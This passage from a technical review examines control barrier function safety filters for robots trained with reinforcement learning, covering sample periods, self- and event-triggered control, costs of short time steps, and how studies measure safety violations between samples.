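At the greatest position in this set, about 1.15, the velocity is −0.58, so the mass is already moving back, and h rises at 1 per second for any action. With Γ = 1, the reserve is 1 over the whole set. M is about 19 if it includes the states reachable in 0.1 seconds, so the theorem allows a sample period of 0.1 seconds for any γ of at least 0.1.

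Many other theorems, including those of Bahati and colleagues and of Taylor and colleagues, guarantee only that some short enough period exists. A designer whose policy runs at 50 updates per second cannot tell from such a theorem whether that is fast enough. The designer can check this rate against the limit from Breeden and colleagues, and every period shorter than the limit also works. But the designer has to establish m over the entire safe set, which is at least as hard as proving that h is a barrier function.

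### Computing how long an action stays safe

A fixed sample period has to be short enough for the most dangerous state, even if the machine rarely reaches it. In self-triggered control, the controller chooses an action and also calculates how long to hold it. Yang, Belta and Tron (2019) do this in three steps in *Self-triggered Control for Safety Critical Systems Using Control Barrier Functions*.

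First, a quadratic program finds the action u_k. Next, the controller bounds how far the state can move while it holds that action. If s is the speed of the state at the sample and L is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, then after τ seconds

‖x(t_k + τ) − x_k‖ ≤ (s/L)(e^(Lτ) − 1)

Finally, it uses this distance to calculate a lower bound on the slack in the barrier condition, meaning the amount by which the action exceeds what the condition requires. The safe period is the time until this bound reaches zero. With several constraints, the shortest safe period applies. The controller never has to solve the equations of motion.

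Suppose a robot that sets its own velocity is 2 metres from a wall, with α = 1 per second. If it approaches at 1 metre per second, its speed limit falls from 2 to 1 metre per second during the first second, so the safe period is one second. If it approaches at its limit of 2 metres per second, the slack and the safe period are both zero, although the robot would take a second to reach the wall.

The method therefore works best while the barrier constraint is inactive. Yang, Belta and Tron prove that the intervals between updates do not shrink to zero as the machine approaches its target, but their proof does not cover the case where the barrier constraint is active. Adding a margin to the program would leave some slack at each sample.

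They also limit each hold so that a measure of the distance to the target does not increase, because an action that is safe for a long time might carry the machine past its target. The next update comes when the shorter of the two periods ends.

In their simulation, a mass with controllable acceleration starts at position 6 with velocity 5 and has to stop at −7 without going below −10. With updates every 0.75 seconds, the mass goes below −10 between the third and fourth seconds. The self-triggered controller keeps it within the limit. The intervals between its updates shrink as the mass nears the limit and settle at 0.3166 seconds near the target.

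This shows that 0.75 seconds is too long for the task. At the maximum permitted speed of 10, the mass could cover 7.5 units in one hold, but the limit is only 3 units beyond the target. Yang, Belta and Tron did not test a fixed period near 0.3 seconds, so the comparison does not show how many updates the variable steps save.

### Acting only when the state calls for it

Event-triggered control updates the action when the state meets a condition, rather than at a time calculated in advance. In the version by Bahati and colleagues, the controller monitors dh/dt + α′(h), where α′ is their loosened decay function, and updates when this sum falls to zero. They prove that there is a minimum time between updates, which rules out Zeno behaviour, where a controller makes infinitely many updates in a finite time. The designer doesn't need to know the minimum time, but the controller has to monitor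 the sum continuously. A digital controller can only check it at intervals, and the sum may fall below zero between checks.

In *Differentiable Predictive Control with Safety Guarantees*, Shaw Cortez, Drgona and colleagues (2022) keep the sample period fixed and use the state only to determine whether the filter runs. They train a neural network policy offline by simulating it ten steps ahead in a model of the system and adjusting it to reduce the tracking error, the control effort and penalties for broken constraints. At each sample, the network's action is applied unchanged if h is above a threshold a. Below the threshold, a quadratic program corrects the action, with a margin for the hold and for disturbances.

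The layer below the threshold must be wide enough that the machine cannot cross it in a single hold. Otherwise the machine could be outside the layer at one sample and past the boundary before the next. If the machine moves at most B metres per second, the threshold must exceed the largest value of h within BT metres of the boundary.

Their example is a one-state system, dx/dt = x + u + w, where the action u is limited to between -2 and 2 and w is a disturbance of up to 0.3. The state has to follow a slowly moving reference, h is 0.2 minus the squared tracking error, and T is 0.01 seconds. Their bounds require a threshold of at least about 0.028, and they use 0.03. With T = 0.1 seconds, the threshold would have to be about 0.185, and the filter would run almost everywhere because h never exceeds 0.2.

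Restricting the filter to this layer also avoids the centre of the corridor, where the gradient of h is zero and so the action has no effect on the condition. With the same h, an earlier version that imposed the condition everywhere would have needed a decay rate of at least 41 per second and an action of nearly 5, above the limit of 2.

In the simulations, a network trained on the wrong reference left the corridor without the filter but stayed inside with it. A properly trained network never entered the layer, so the filter never had to solve an optimization program. Shaw Cortez, Drgona and colleagues report that a thin layer can make the action switch abruptly between extremes as the filter turns on and off. Their method also requires h to have relative degree 1.

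### What short steps cost the learner

Every bound so far favours short steps, but short steps can make learning harder. Q-learning methods estimate an action value Q(x, u), the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action u in state x for one step and then follows its policy. The state value V(x) is the total it can expect if it follows its policy from the start. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, prove that Q(x, u) approaches V(x) as the step shrinks.

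During one step of length T, the agent collects a reward proportional to T and the state moves a distance proportional to T. Under smoothness assumptions, the action can therefore change the total by only a similar amount:

Q(x, u) = V(x) + T·A(x, u) + smaller terms

A is the advantage rate, the gain or loss per second from choosing u instead of the policy's action.

Suppose a wrong action reduces reward by 1 unit per second, and the network's estimates for different actions have independent errors of about 0.05. At 10 updates per second, one wrong action reduces reward by 0.1, twice the error. At 50 updates per second, the reduction is 0.02. At 1,000 it is 0.001, one fiftieth of the error, so the network ranks the actions almost at random.

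Other settings, such as the discount factor, also depend on the step size. A discount of 0.99 per step gives an agent a horizon of about 100 steps, which is 10 seconds at 10 updates per second but only 0.1 seconds at 1,000. To keep the same horizon in seconds, the designer has to move the discount closer to 1 as T shrinks.

Random exploration also weakens as steps get shorter. If a robot picks a velocity of plus or minus 1 metre per second at random for each step, its typical displacement after one second is 32 centimetres with steps of 0.1 seconds, but 3 centimetres with steps of 0.001 seconds. Tallec and colleagues prove that if an agent replaces its action with a random one with a fixed probability at each step, its path becomes deterministic as T goes to zero. Noise that stays correlated over a fixed physical time avoids this.

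To address vanishing action values, they learn V and A with separate networks and scale the learning rates in proportion to T. They compared this method with DDPG, a standard Q-learning method for continuous actions, on five simulated control tasks. As the steps became shorter, DDPG performed worse on two tasks and less consistently on a third. The new method was fairly robust on three tasks, but not clearly so on Half-Cheetah, a running robot, and noise obscured the results on the fifth task. They did not test policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which adjust the policy directly and are common in robotics. They suggest that some of these methods may be less sensitive to the step size.

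Shorter steps also mean more decisions between an action and its consequences. Blanchet, Hao and Xu (2026), in *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions*, examine how this affects regret, the total reward a learner loses relative to the best policy. The leading term in an earlier regret bound grows with the fourth power of the number of steps per episode, so halving the step size in an episode of fixed duration multiplies the term by 16.

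They show that this growth is avoidable for a class of noisy systems. After k episodes, the error in the slope of Q with respect to the action is proportional to T/√k. Under their assumptions, the loss in each step is proportional to this squared error divided by T, which is T/k. An episode of D seconds has D/T steps, so its total loss is proportional to D/k, and T cancels. The total loss over K episodes therefore grows only as the logarithm of K. The bound can still grow exponentially with D, and data and computation still increase as the steps shrink.

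*PhiBE-Q-Learning* (Zhu, 2026) redefines the action value so that it still depends on the action as T goes to zero. The method estimates rates of change from pairs of successive states and involves only one unknown function, unlike the method of Tallec and colleagues. Its convergence proofs do not yet account for the error from finite data.

In experiments, an intermediate step length often works best. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Closed-Loop Airfoil Flow Control* (2025) reports that a controller for the airflow around a wing section improved as the update interval fell from 0.35 to 0.07 in the simulation's time units, and did worse at shorter intervals. For a device that drives a fluid with four rollers, *Reinforcement-learning-assisted control of four-roll mills* (2025) recommends an interval at least about as long as the flow takes to respond, so that the agent can observe its action's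 effect.

*Instance-Dependent Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) looks for the longest gap between measurements that still lets an agent learn in the fewest episodes. This gap was longer in more random environments, and even with little or no randomness it was longer than the shortest gap tested.

### Policies that choose their own step

Some policies learn how long to hold an action. In *TARC* (2025), by Sukhija, Treven and colleagues, the policy outputs an action and the number of time steps to hold it, and each new decision slightly reduces the reward. On a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, the policy made 16.7 decisions per second while the robot stood still and up to 50 when someone pushed it.

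In simulation, the adaptive policy earned as much reward as a policy with a fixed rate of 50 decisions per second while making fewer than half as many decisions. A fixed rate of 20, close to the adaptive policy's average, gave a similar mean reward but less reliable training. Over five training runs, the mean reward ranged from 21.5 to 31.7 with the fixed rate of 20 and from 29.7 to 30.6 with the adaptive policy.

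Sukhija and colleagues contrast their approach with event-triggered and self-triggered control, which rely on hand-designed conditions. Their policy learns its timing from reward alone, so it has no safety guarantee. If a barrier filter ran only when such a policy made a decision, its margin would have to cover the longest hold. Lengthening the hold from 20 to 60 milliseconds makes the physical margin of the second-derivative method nine times as large for the same γ. The controller could instead cut off each hold at its safe period, or run the filter more often than the policy.

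### A fast filter under a slow policy

The policy and the filter can use different time steps. A policy might propose an action every 20 milliseconds, while the filter measures the state and corrects that proposal every millisecond. The machine then holds each filtered action for one millisecond, and this is the T in the safety proof because the margins limit what can happen while the applied action stays constant. The policy's nominal action can be arbitrarily old, since the barrier condition does not depend on where it came from.

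The robot starts 0.2 metres from a line, with α = 15 per second and a policy that always commands full speed forwards. With one filtered action every 0.1 seconds, it ended the first hold 0.1 metres past the line. If the filter runs every 0.01 seconds under the same policy, each hold reduces the remaining distance by at most 15 per cent. After ten holds, during which the policy makes only one decision, the robot is still 3.9 centimetres short of the line.

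For the disc with a top speed of 2 metres per second and γ = 1, the second-derivative method has a physical margin in h of 0.0016 when each hold lasts 20 milliseconds and 0.000004 when each hold lasts 1 millisecond.

This gain depends on fresh measurements. If the state estimate changes only every 20 milliseconds, a faster filter returns the same action between updates, so the effective hold is still 20 milliseconds. A faster filter also doesn't prevent chatter where the condition no longer depends on the action, as in the quadrotor model of Brunke and colleagues.

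The filter must also finish its calculation before the next update. The quadratic program in the simulation by Yang, Belta and Tron took about 1.9 milliseconds, too long for 1,000 updates per second. Mestres and colleagues reduce the computation, without lengthening the hold, by storing which constraints were active at the previous state. At the new state, a few algebraic tests check whether the same constraints are still active. If they are, an explicit formula gives the action; otherwise, the program calls the solver.

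Many robots run a fast low-level controller beneath the policy. On the Go1, it turns the policy's commands into motor torques. If the barrier filter corrects the commands before they reach this controller, the command is the held action, and the proof covers the time between commands. The designer must then include the controller in f and g. A filter that corrects the torques holds each one for a shorter time.

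A slow policy can still perform well if the lower layer does more than hold a constant action. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (2026), each decision determines a short segment of trajectory, which the machine follows until the next decision. Lengthening the segments from 32 to 128 milliseconds reduced this method's performance only a little, and by less than it did for the other controllers tested.

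A filter that runs faster than the policy also affects the policy's training data. During a policy step of 20 milliseconds, a filter that runs every millisecond may apply 20 different actions. If only the last action is recorded, the data pair the whole change in state with an action that lasted one millisecond. Recording the action the policy proposed avoids this error, provided the filter also runs at its full rate in the training simulation.

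## Which conditions learning systems use, and how they fare

Reinforcement learning already describes control as a sequence of steps, so many systems with a barrier filter enforce the discrete-time condition. Others apply the continuous condition at each sample because it is linear in the action. Yang and colleagues sort earlier work into these two groups. The discrete-time group includes *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) and *Safe Spacecraft Inspection via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Discrete Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024). The continuous group includes *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Emam, Notomista and colleagues, 2021).

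Neither condition covers the time between samples by itself. Shaw Cortez, Drgona and colleagues add a margin for it to the filter around their neural network policy. Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, keep the nominal controller fixed and train a network to predict the cost of future corrections. They prove that the straight paths of their model stay clear of obstacles between samples. The hold times in these examples differ by a factor of 15:

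| System | Condition | Hold | Between samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw Cortez, Drgona and colleagues, one-state example | Continuous | 10 ms | A margin covers the hold |
| Yang and colleagues, humanoid | Continuous, in training only | 20 ms | No cover |
| Squires and colleagues, aircraft | Discrete-time | 100 ms | No cover |
| Autenrieb and colleagues, quadrotor model | Discrete-time | 150 ms | A proof for the model's paths |

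### Learning the next sampled state

Cheng and colleagues start from a rough model of the machine. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates a function together with its uncertainty, learns the difference between the next state that this model predicts and the one the machine reaches. Their barrier functions are affine, h(x) = p·x + q, which keeps the condition linear in the action. The filter requires

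p·(f(x_k) + g(x_k)u_k + μ(x_k)) + q − c|p|·σ(x_k) ≥ (1−γ)h(x_k) − ε

Here f and g belong to the rough discrete-time model, μ is the learned correction and σ is its standard deviation. The number c sets the confidence level, and c = 2 gives about 95 per cent. The slack ε carries a very large penalty and lets the program return an action even when no action within the motor limits is safe.

If the slack never exceeds ε and the learned uncertainty bounds hold, h stays at or above −ε/γ at the samples, the same bound as for an error of ε in a learned barrier. Cheng and colleagues tested the method on an inverted pendulum and on a car that follows other cars. They report that it stayed safe throughout training and learned faster than the same algorithms without the filter.

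The training data come from actions that the machine held for a full step, so a model fitted to them can correct the errors of an Euler step if its form allows. The correction μ depends only on the state, which is too restrictive for some machines. For the braking mass, an Euler step omits the term (T²/2)u, which depends on the action. At 10 updates per second and an acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, this term is 2.5 centimetres.

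Two later methods also learn how the action affects the next state. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, include a part in the correction that multiplies the action. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, describe the state by a longer list of features z, chosen so that the next step is nearly linear:

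z_{k+1} ≈ Az_k + Bu_k

They fit both matrices to data and use a barrier function that is affine in z, so the filter is a quadratic program.

The fitted matrix B also shows that a force has little effect in one step, which is a problem for the braking mass too. For a quadrotor with a minimum altitude, Kushwaha and Biron found that the action's weight in the condition was only about 0.00005. When they added vertical speed to the barrier function, the weight rose fortyfold.

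A learned one-step model depends on the sample period of its training data. If the robot later runs at a different rate, the designer has to refit the model and its error margin, and the same γ gives a different decay rate per second. The continuous condition uses rates of change, so its model can be reused at a new sample period, although the error from holding the input constant between samples changes.

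### Confidence per step and safety per run

Shorter steps also weaken statistical guarantees, because a run of the same duration contains more of them. Kushwaha and Biron set their margin at a high percentile of the prediction errors on 2,000 held-out transitions. This limits the chance that the error in one step exceeds the margin. To limit that chance over a whole run, they add up the chances for every step and every barrier.

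With 1,000 steps, two barriers and a total failure probability of 2 per cent, each check may fail with a probability of 1 in 100,000. Two thousand transitions are too few to estimate such a rare error, so the formula returns an infinite margin, which no action can satisfy. About 100,000 transitions would be enough. Halving the sample period doubles the number of steps in the same run, so the method then needs about 200,000.

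This calculation also assumes that the held-out data resemble what the robot encounters later. Kushwaha and Biron acknowledge that this assumption is generally false during training, because the policy keeps changing.

Their γ is 0.9 per step, so outside the safe set h has to recover nine tenths of its deficit by the next sample. In a simulated walking task with a speed limit, the lowest h per episode averaged −7.8. With the margin added, the condition requires h to rise from there to about −0.1 by the next sample. This requirement is severe, and the filter probably has to use slack because the motors cannot meet it. Kushwaha and Biron, however, write that a negative bound like this is trivially satisfied and disables the filter.

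### Disturbance bounds and the hold

Emam and colleagues make the filter a differentiable layer in a model-based learning system, so the learner can account for its corrections. They use robust barrier functions, which tighten the continuous condition to allow for uncertainty in the dynamics. They also learn the task reward separately from the safety constraints, so they can transfer it without further training.

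A large enough allowance for disturbances can also cover the hold. In the disc example, the hold needs a margin of 0.4. Allowing for a velocity disturbance of 0.2 metres per second tightens the condition by exactly 0.4 at the edge, so a robot in calm conditions would stay inside the disc. But a disturbance of that size would use up the whole allowance and leave no margin for the hold.

An experiment in which a robust filter prevents violations doesn't show that the filter accounts for the input being held constant between samples, because the real disturbances may have been smaller than the bound.

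### A bound for training in simulation

Yang and colleagues filter actions during training so that the policy can later run without the filter. They also analyse what the continuous condition guarantees when a simulator applies it once per step. Their lemma concerns a robot that sets its own velocity, dq/dt = v, with a continuously differentiable h. After one step,

h(q + Tv) = h(q) + T∇h(q)·v + R(q, Tv)

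where R is the error of the linear approximation. It shrinks faster than the length of the step. The continuous condition keeps ∇h(q)·v at or above −αh(q), so

h(q + Tv) ≥ (1 − αT)h(q) − |R(q, Tv)|

The theorem applies this inequality repeatedly. Let μ be the largest value of |R| over the states that the robot visits. Each step can lower h by a further μ, but the factor 1 − αT shrinks the effect of earlier errors. They form a geometric series whose sum is at most μ/(αT), which gives

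h(q_k) ≥ (1 − αT)^k h(q_0) − μ/(αT)

provided that αT is above zero and at most 1. The last term goes to zero with T because μ shrinks faster than T does.

For the robot that ended up circling outside the disc, the bound allows h to fall to −0.4, which is exactly where h settled. So the theorem limits the size of the breach at the samples but does not guarantee invariance. For a round obstacle the bound is looser than necessary, because R is positive there and the theorem subtracts its absolute value.

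The theorem also assumes that the sampled robot never leaves some closed and bounded set K. K may contain unsafe states, so this does not assume that the robot stays safe. But the designer has to establish that the robot stays in K before using the theorem to bound how far it strays from the safe set. The theorem still applies with exploration noise if the filter runs after the noise is added, because the proof requires only bounded velocities that satisfy the condition.

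### Which time step the theorem refers to

Yang and colleagues conclude that continuous-time methods apply directly to simulated training when the step is small, typically at most 0.01 seconds. The theorem gives no such threshold, because the breach also depends on speed, curvature and α. They refer readers to other work for safety between samples.

Their humanoid simulation advances in steps of 0.005 seconds, but the policy updates 50 times per second, so each decision lasts four simulation steps. The theorem's T is the time between filtered actions. If the filter runs only when the policy does, T is 0.02 seconds, and the possible breach is about four times as large as it would be if the filter ran at every simulation step. For a robot that walks at 1 metre per second inside the disc with α = 1, the settled breach is 1 centimetre for T = 0.02 and 2.5 millimetres for T = 0.005.

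Neither figure is a guarantee for the humanoid. The theorem assumes that a commanded velocity takes effect at once, but the humanoid's policy outputs target positions for 12 leg joints, and the body takes time to reach the velocity those targets imply. The robot also has no filter during deployment, so nothing enforces the barrier condition at any sample.

### Only the nearest obstacle

In their navigation task, a simulated robot must reach a goal in a square room with round obstacles. The barrier function h is the distance to the nearest obstacle or wall, and the filter uses only the gradient for that object. This leaves a single constraint, which the closed formula can handle without a solver.

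The theorem does not cover this h, because the lemma requires a continuously differentiable function and h is not differentiable where two objects are equally near. This matters when a policy drives the robot into a corner of the room.

Suppose the robot is about 1 centimetre from each of two perpendicular walls, with α = 1 per second, and the policy commands 1 metre per second towards both. The filter restricts only the motion towards the nearer wall. With T = 0.02 seconds, the robot moves 2 centimetres towards the other wall in one hold and crosses it. That wall now has the lower h, so the filter restricts motion towards it instead of the first wall, and the robot then crosses the first wall too.

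If the walls are only lines on the floor, the robot continues outwards in this way at an average of nearly half a metre per second in each direction. After one second it is about 39 centimetres past both lines, and it settles roughly 1 metre past them. A shorter sample period makes the constraints alternate faster, but it does not help because each still applies only half the time. In the theorem, the approximation error at the corner is proportional to T, so μ/(αT) does not shrink.

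One constraint per object would stop the robot in front of both walls. As shown earlier for convex barriers, it would also keep this robot's straight path safe between samples. The controller would then have to solve a quadratic program with several constraints or use an explicit formula, such as the one by Mestres and colleagues.

### Training with the filter and then removing it

Yang and colleagues combine the filter with an extra reward. One part penalises a proposed action by how far it falls short of the barrier condition. The other part penalises the proposed action's distance from the filtered action and never falls below −1. The policy therefore learns to propose actions that need no correction.

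They trained four versions of the navigation policy in 4,096 parallel environments. Then they measured how often each version reached the goal in 1,000 random test environments:

| Training | With filter in the test | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

A policy trained with the filter alone came to depend on it, and without the filter it did worse than a policy trained with no protection. This is plausible because the filter had corrected every unsafe proposal and the reward did not discourage them.

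Most of the benefit that remains after the filter is removed comes from the extra reward. Adding the filter to training raised success from 91.9 to 92.7 per cent, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in 1,000 environments. The filter helped when Yang and colleagues added random velocity errors with a standard deviation of 20 per cent of top speed. With these errors and no filter, success was 91.7 per cent for the system trained with both the filter and the reward, and 87.6 per cent for the one trained with the reward alone. The filter also prevented violations during training, which matters more if training happens on a real machine.

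The ablation provides little evidence about the theorem, because these rates measure completed tasks and the ablation varies the filter, the reward and the noise but not the sample period. The robot moves in straight lines around round obstacles, so the hold between samples should cause few breaches.

The team also trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation and tested it without a filter. In one test, an operator commanded the robot to walk into obstacles. The robot located them with a camera, approximated them as cylinders, and changed its velocity to avoid them. In another test, without visual input, it climbed stairs, including outdoor steps 14 and 15 centimetres high.

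For the stairs, h is the distance between the swinging foot and a vertical plane at the next riser. The robot climbed steps 30 centimetres high with a policy trained using the barrier terms, but caught its feet and stumbled with a policy trained without them. Training with the barrier terms also included a modified reward for lifting the feet and a penalty on contact forces, so the barrier terms may not explain all of the improvement.

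The plane is flat, but a foot on a rotating leg follows a curve. If the foot is 0.7 metres from the hip and the leg swings at 3 radians per second, the foot departs from its tangent by 1.3 millimetres in 0.02 seconds. This is small compared with the likely errors of a robot that climbs without vision.

### Raising the decay rate on a humanoid

For a robot that sets its own velocity, overshoot at a flat wall depends on the product αT, so raising α at a fixed sample period tests part of what a longer period would do. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) includes such a test among the baselines for its learned safety filter. The baseline applies the continuous condition to the velocity command of a simulated G1, as if the robot could change its velocity instantly.

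The robot had to walk near regions that it must not enter. Over 4,096 trajectories, the results were:

| Filter | Safe while walking | Safe after a push | Return while walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 21.53% | 2,428 |
| Barrier, α = 0 | 99.95% | 84.52% | 2,094 |
| Barrier, α = 0.1 | 99.95% | 83.35% | 2,182 |
| Barrier, α = 1 | 99.71% | 78.56% | 2,362 |
| Barrier, α = 5 | 94.80% | 60.11% | 2,373 |
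| Learned filter | 99.95% | 85.45% | 2,365 |

As α rises from 1 to 5, the return barely increases, but the share of unsafe walks grows from 0.29 to 5.2 per cent. Holding the action constant between updates is probably not the main cause, because αT is only 0.1 when α is 5 at 50 updates per second, the rate Zhang and colleagues use on their real robot.

The delay before the body follows a new command is a more likely explanation. Suppose the velocity approaches the command with a time constant of τ seconds. If the command is always the fastest the filter permits, the distance d to a flat boundary then obeys

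τ d²d/dt² + dd/dt + αd = 0

and the robot overshoots if ατ is above 1/4. With α = 1, it can have a time constant of up to 0.25 seconds without overshooting. With α = 5, the limit is 0.05 seconds, which is short for a walking humanoid. A filter that runs faster would not remove this delay, so the designer has to include it in the model or choose a smaller α.

The sensors add another interval. On the real G1, laser scans of the surroundings arrive 10 times per second, and the controller uses each scan until the next one arrives. A person walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second covers 15 centimetres between scans. The policy updates 50 times per second, but between scans it receives new information only about the robot's own body.

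### How studies count violations

A policy can also train with its filter permanently in place. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that such training can reach the same long-run reward as the best safe policy. The proof requires a filter that blocks every action leading out of the largest set of states in which the machine can stay safe, and changes no other action. The paper's model of the task contains only the states at successive steps.

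A perfect filter for this model might approve a dangerous action, such as moving at 8 metres per second, which took a robot through a round obstacle between two safe samples. If the state on the far side is otherwise safe, the filter must leave the action unchanged. The robot would collide with a solid obstacle in a simulator, but it could drive through a forbidden zone on the floor. If that shortcut earns more reward, training encourages the learner to take it.

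The theorem could also cover the time between samples if the state recorded the lowest h since the previous decision and the designer counted a negative value as a failure. Oh and colleagues trained a simulated car for 100,000 steps on one task and 150,000 on another, with five runs each. The filter that checked a simulated stopping manoeuvre before each action had no recorded violations.

Studies measure safety in different ways:

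| Study | Measure |
|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | Total number of violations during training |
| Zhang and colleagues | Share of trajectories without a violation |
| Zhou and colleagues | Lowest h over all training episodes of a run |
| Kushwaha and Biron | Share of steps with h below zero |

Each of these measures uses states at discrete steps, so it can miss a breach shorter than the time step T. If the breach lasts b seconds and its timing is random, the chance of recording it is b/T. The drone that can fly through a thin wall between checks spends 10 milliseconds inside it. The simulator checks every 20 milliseconds, so it records only half of these passes on average.

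The timing of breaches is often not random. A filter with the discrete-time condition keeps h at or above zero whenever the simulator checks it, so any breach happens between samples, as when the pendulum swung past its limit and returned by the next sample. A count of zero breaches at the samples then confirms that the filter met its own condition, but gives little information about the path between samples.

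How much a count of violations at the samples misses depends on the shape of the safe set. Zhou and colleagues keep a cart inside an ellipse of positions and velocities, using γ = 0.7. The lowest h was positive in all 100 repetitions and averaged 0.042. Without the margin for model error, only 19 runs stayed safe. As with the disc, the path between two safe samples can leave the ellipse only by bending. At 50 samples per second and an acceleration of 10 metres per second squared, bending moves the cart by at most half a millimetre. This changes h by about 0.0004, so checking at the samples is good enough for this task.

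Zhou and colleagues' simulated quadrotor stayed safe in 98 of 100 runs. With 100 runs, the true failure rate remains somewhat uncertain, since even a perfect record would be compatible with a rate of up to about 3 per cent.

The figures from Kushwaha and Biron raise a more basic problem. They report violation rates and also a cost from the benchmark software. In two locomotion tasks, the cost of every unfiltered method is exactly 1,000 times its violation rate, so the two appear to count the same events. With the filter, they disagree:

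| Task | Method | Cost | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | No filter | 979 | 97.9% |
| HalfCheetah | Barrier filter | 191 | 82.8% |
| Walker | No filter | 778 | 77.8% |
| Walker | Barrier filter | 66 | 37.0% |

Shorter episodes are an unlikely explanation, because the filtered policies would then have earned more reward per step than the unfiltered ones.

The cart-and-pole results show a similar mismatch. The filter reduced the violation rate from 23 per cent to zero in the balancing task, but the cost was 9.6 with and without it. Kushwaha and Biron also report a lowest h of about 1.94, although the cart may move only 0.2 metres to either side and so can never be more than 0.2 metres from the nearer limit. Both results would make sense if the filter's h used a different scale or limit from the benchmark. The zero and the 23 per cent would then be rates of different events.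 On HalfCheetah, the lower cost fits better with the 70 per cent fall in reward, which suggests that the filter did slow the robot considerably.

### Measuring the path between samples

Autenrieb and colleagues measure clearance both at and between samples. Their simulated quadrotor flies past two spheres with a hold of 0.15 seconds. For each sphere, h is the distance to its surface plus 0.6 seconds times the quadrotor's speed away from it. If both h and the distance are positive at a sample, the quadrotor is approaching too slowly to reach the sphere within 0.6 seconds, so the next 0.15 seconds of straight flight are safe.

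For one starting state, they computed the smallest clearance at the samples and along the straight lines between them:

| Filter | At samples | Between samples |
|---|---|---|
| Standard barrier filter | 6.2 cm | 6.0 cm |
| With learned future cost | 21.7 cm | 21.5 cm |
| Planning 15 steps ahead | 22.2 cm | 22.1 cm |

The loss of about 2 millimetres agrees with a simple estimate. If two samples are a distance L apart and equally far from a sphere of radius R, the straight line between them passes closer to the sphere than the samples do, by about L²/(8R). For a radius of 2 metres and a speed of 1.2 metres per second, this is 2 millimetres. At 3.3 metres per second it would be 1.5 centimetres.

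The learned cost increased the clearance because the filter corrected the flight earlier. Across 100 starting states, it also roughly halved the total size of the corrections compared with the standard filter. Each decision took an average of 3.3 milliseconds, compared with 25 for the planner.

These clearances apply to a model that keeps its initial velocity throughout each hold. A real quadrotor accelerates during that time. At 3.2 metres per second squared, the limit along each horizontal axis, it would end the hold 3.6 centimetres from the predicted position. That error is more than half the standard filter's clearance, but it may point away from the sphere if the quadrotor is already accelerating away from it.

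When a simulator's physics steps are shorter than the policy's, h can be recorded at more points along the path with little extra computation. In Yang and colleagues' humanoid simulation, the physics engine computes three intermediate states between consecutive policy decisions. If h is recorded at those states too, a robot walking at 1 metre per second is never more than 2.5 millimetres from a recorded position, compared with 1 centimetre otherwise.
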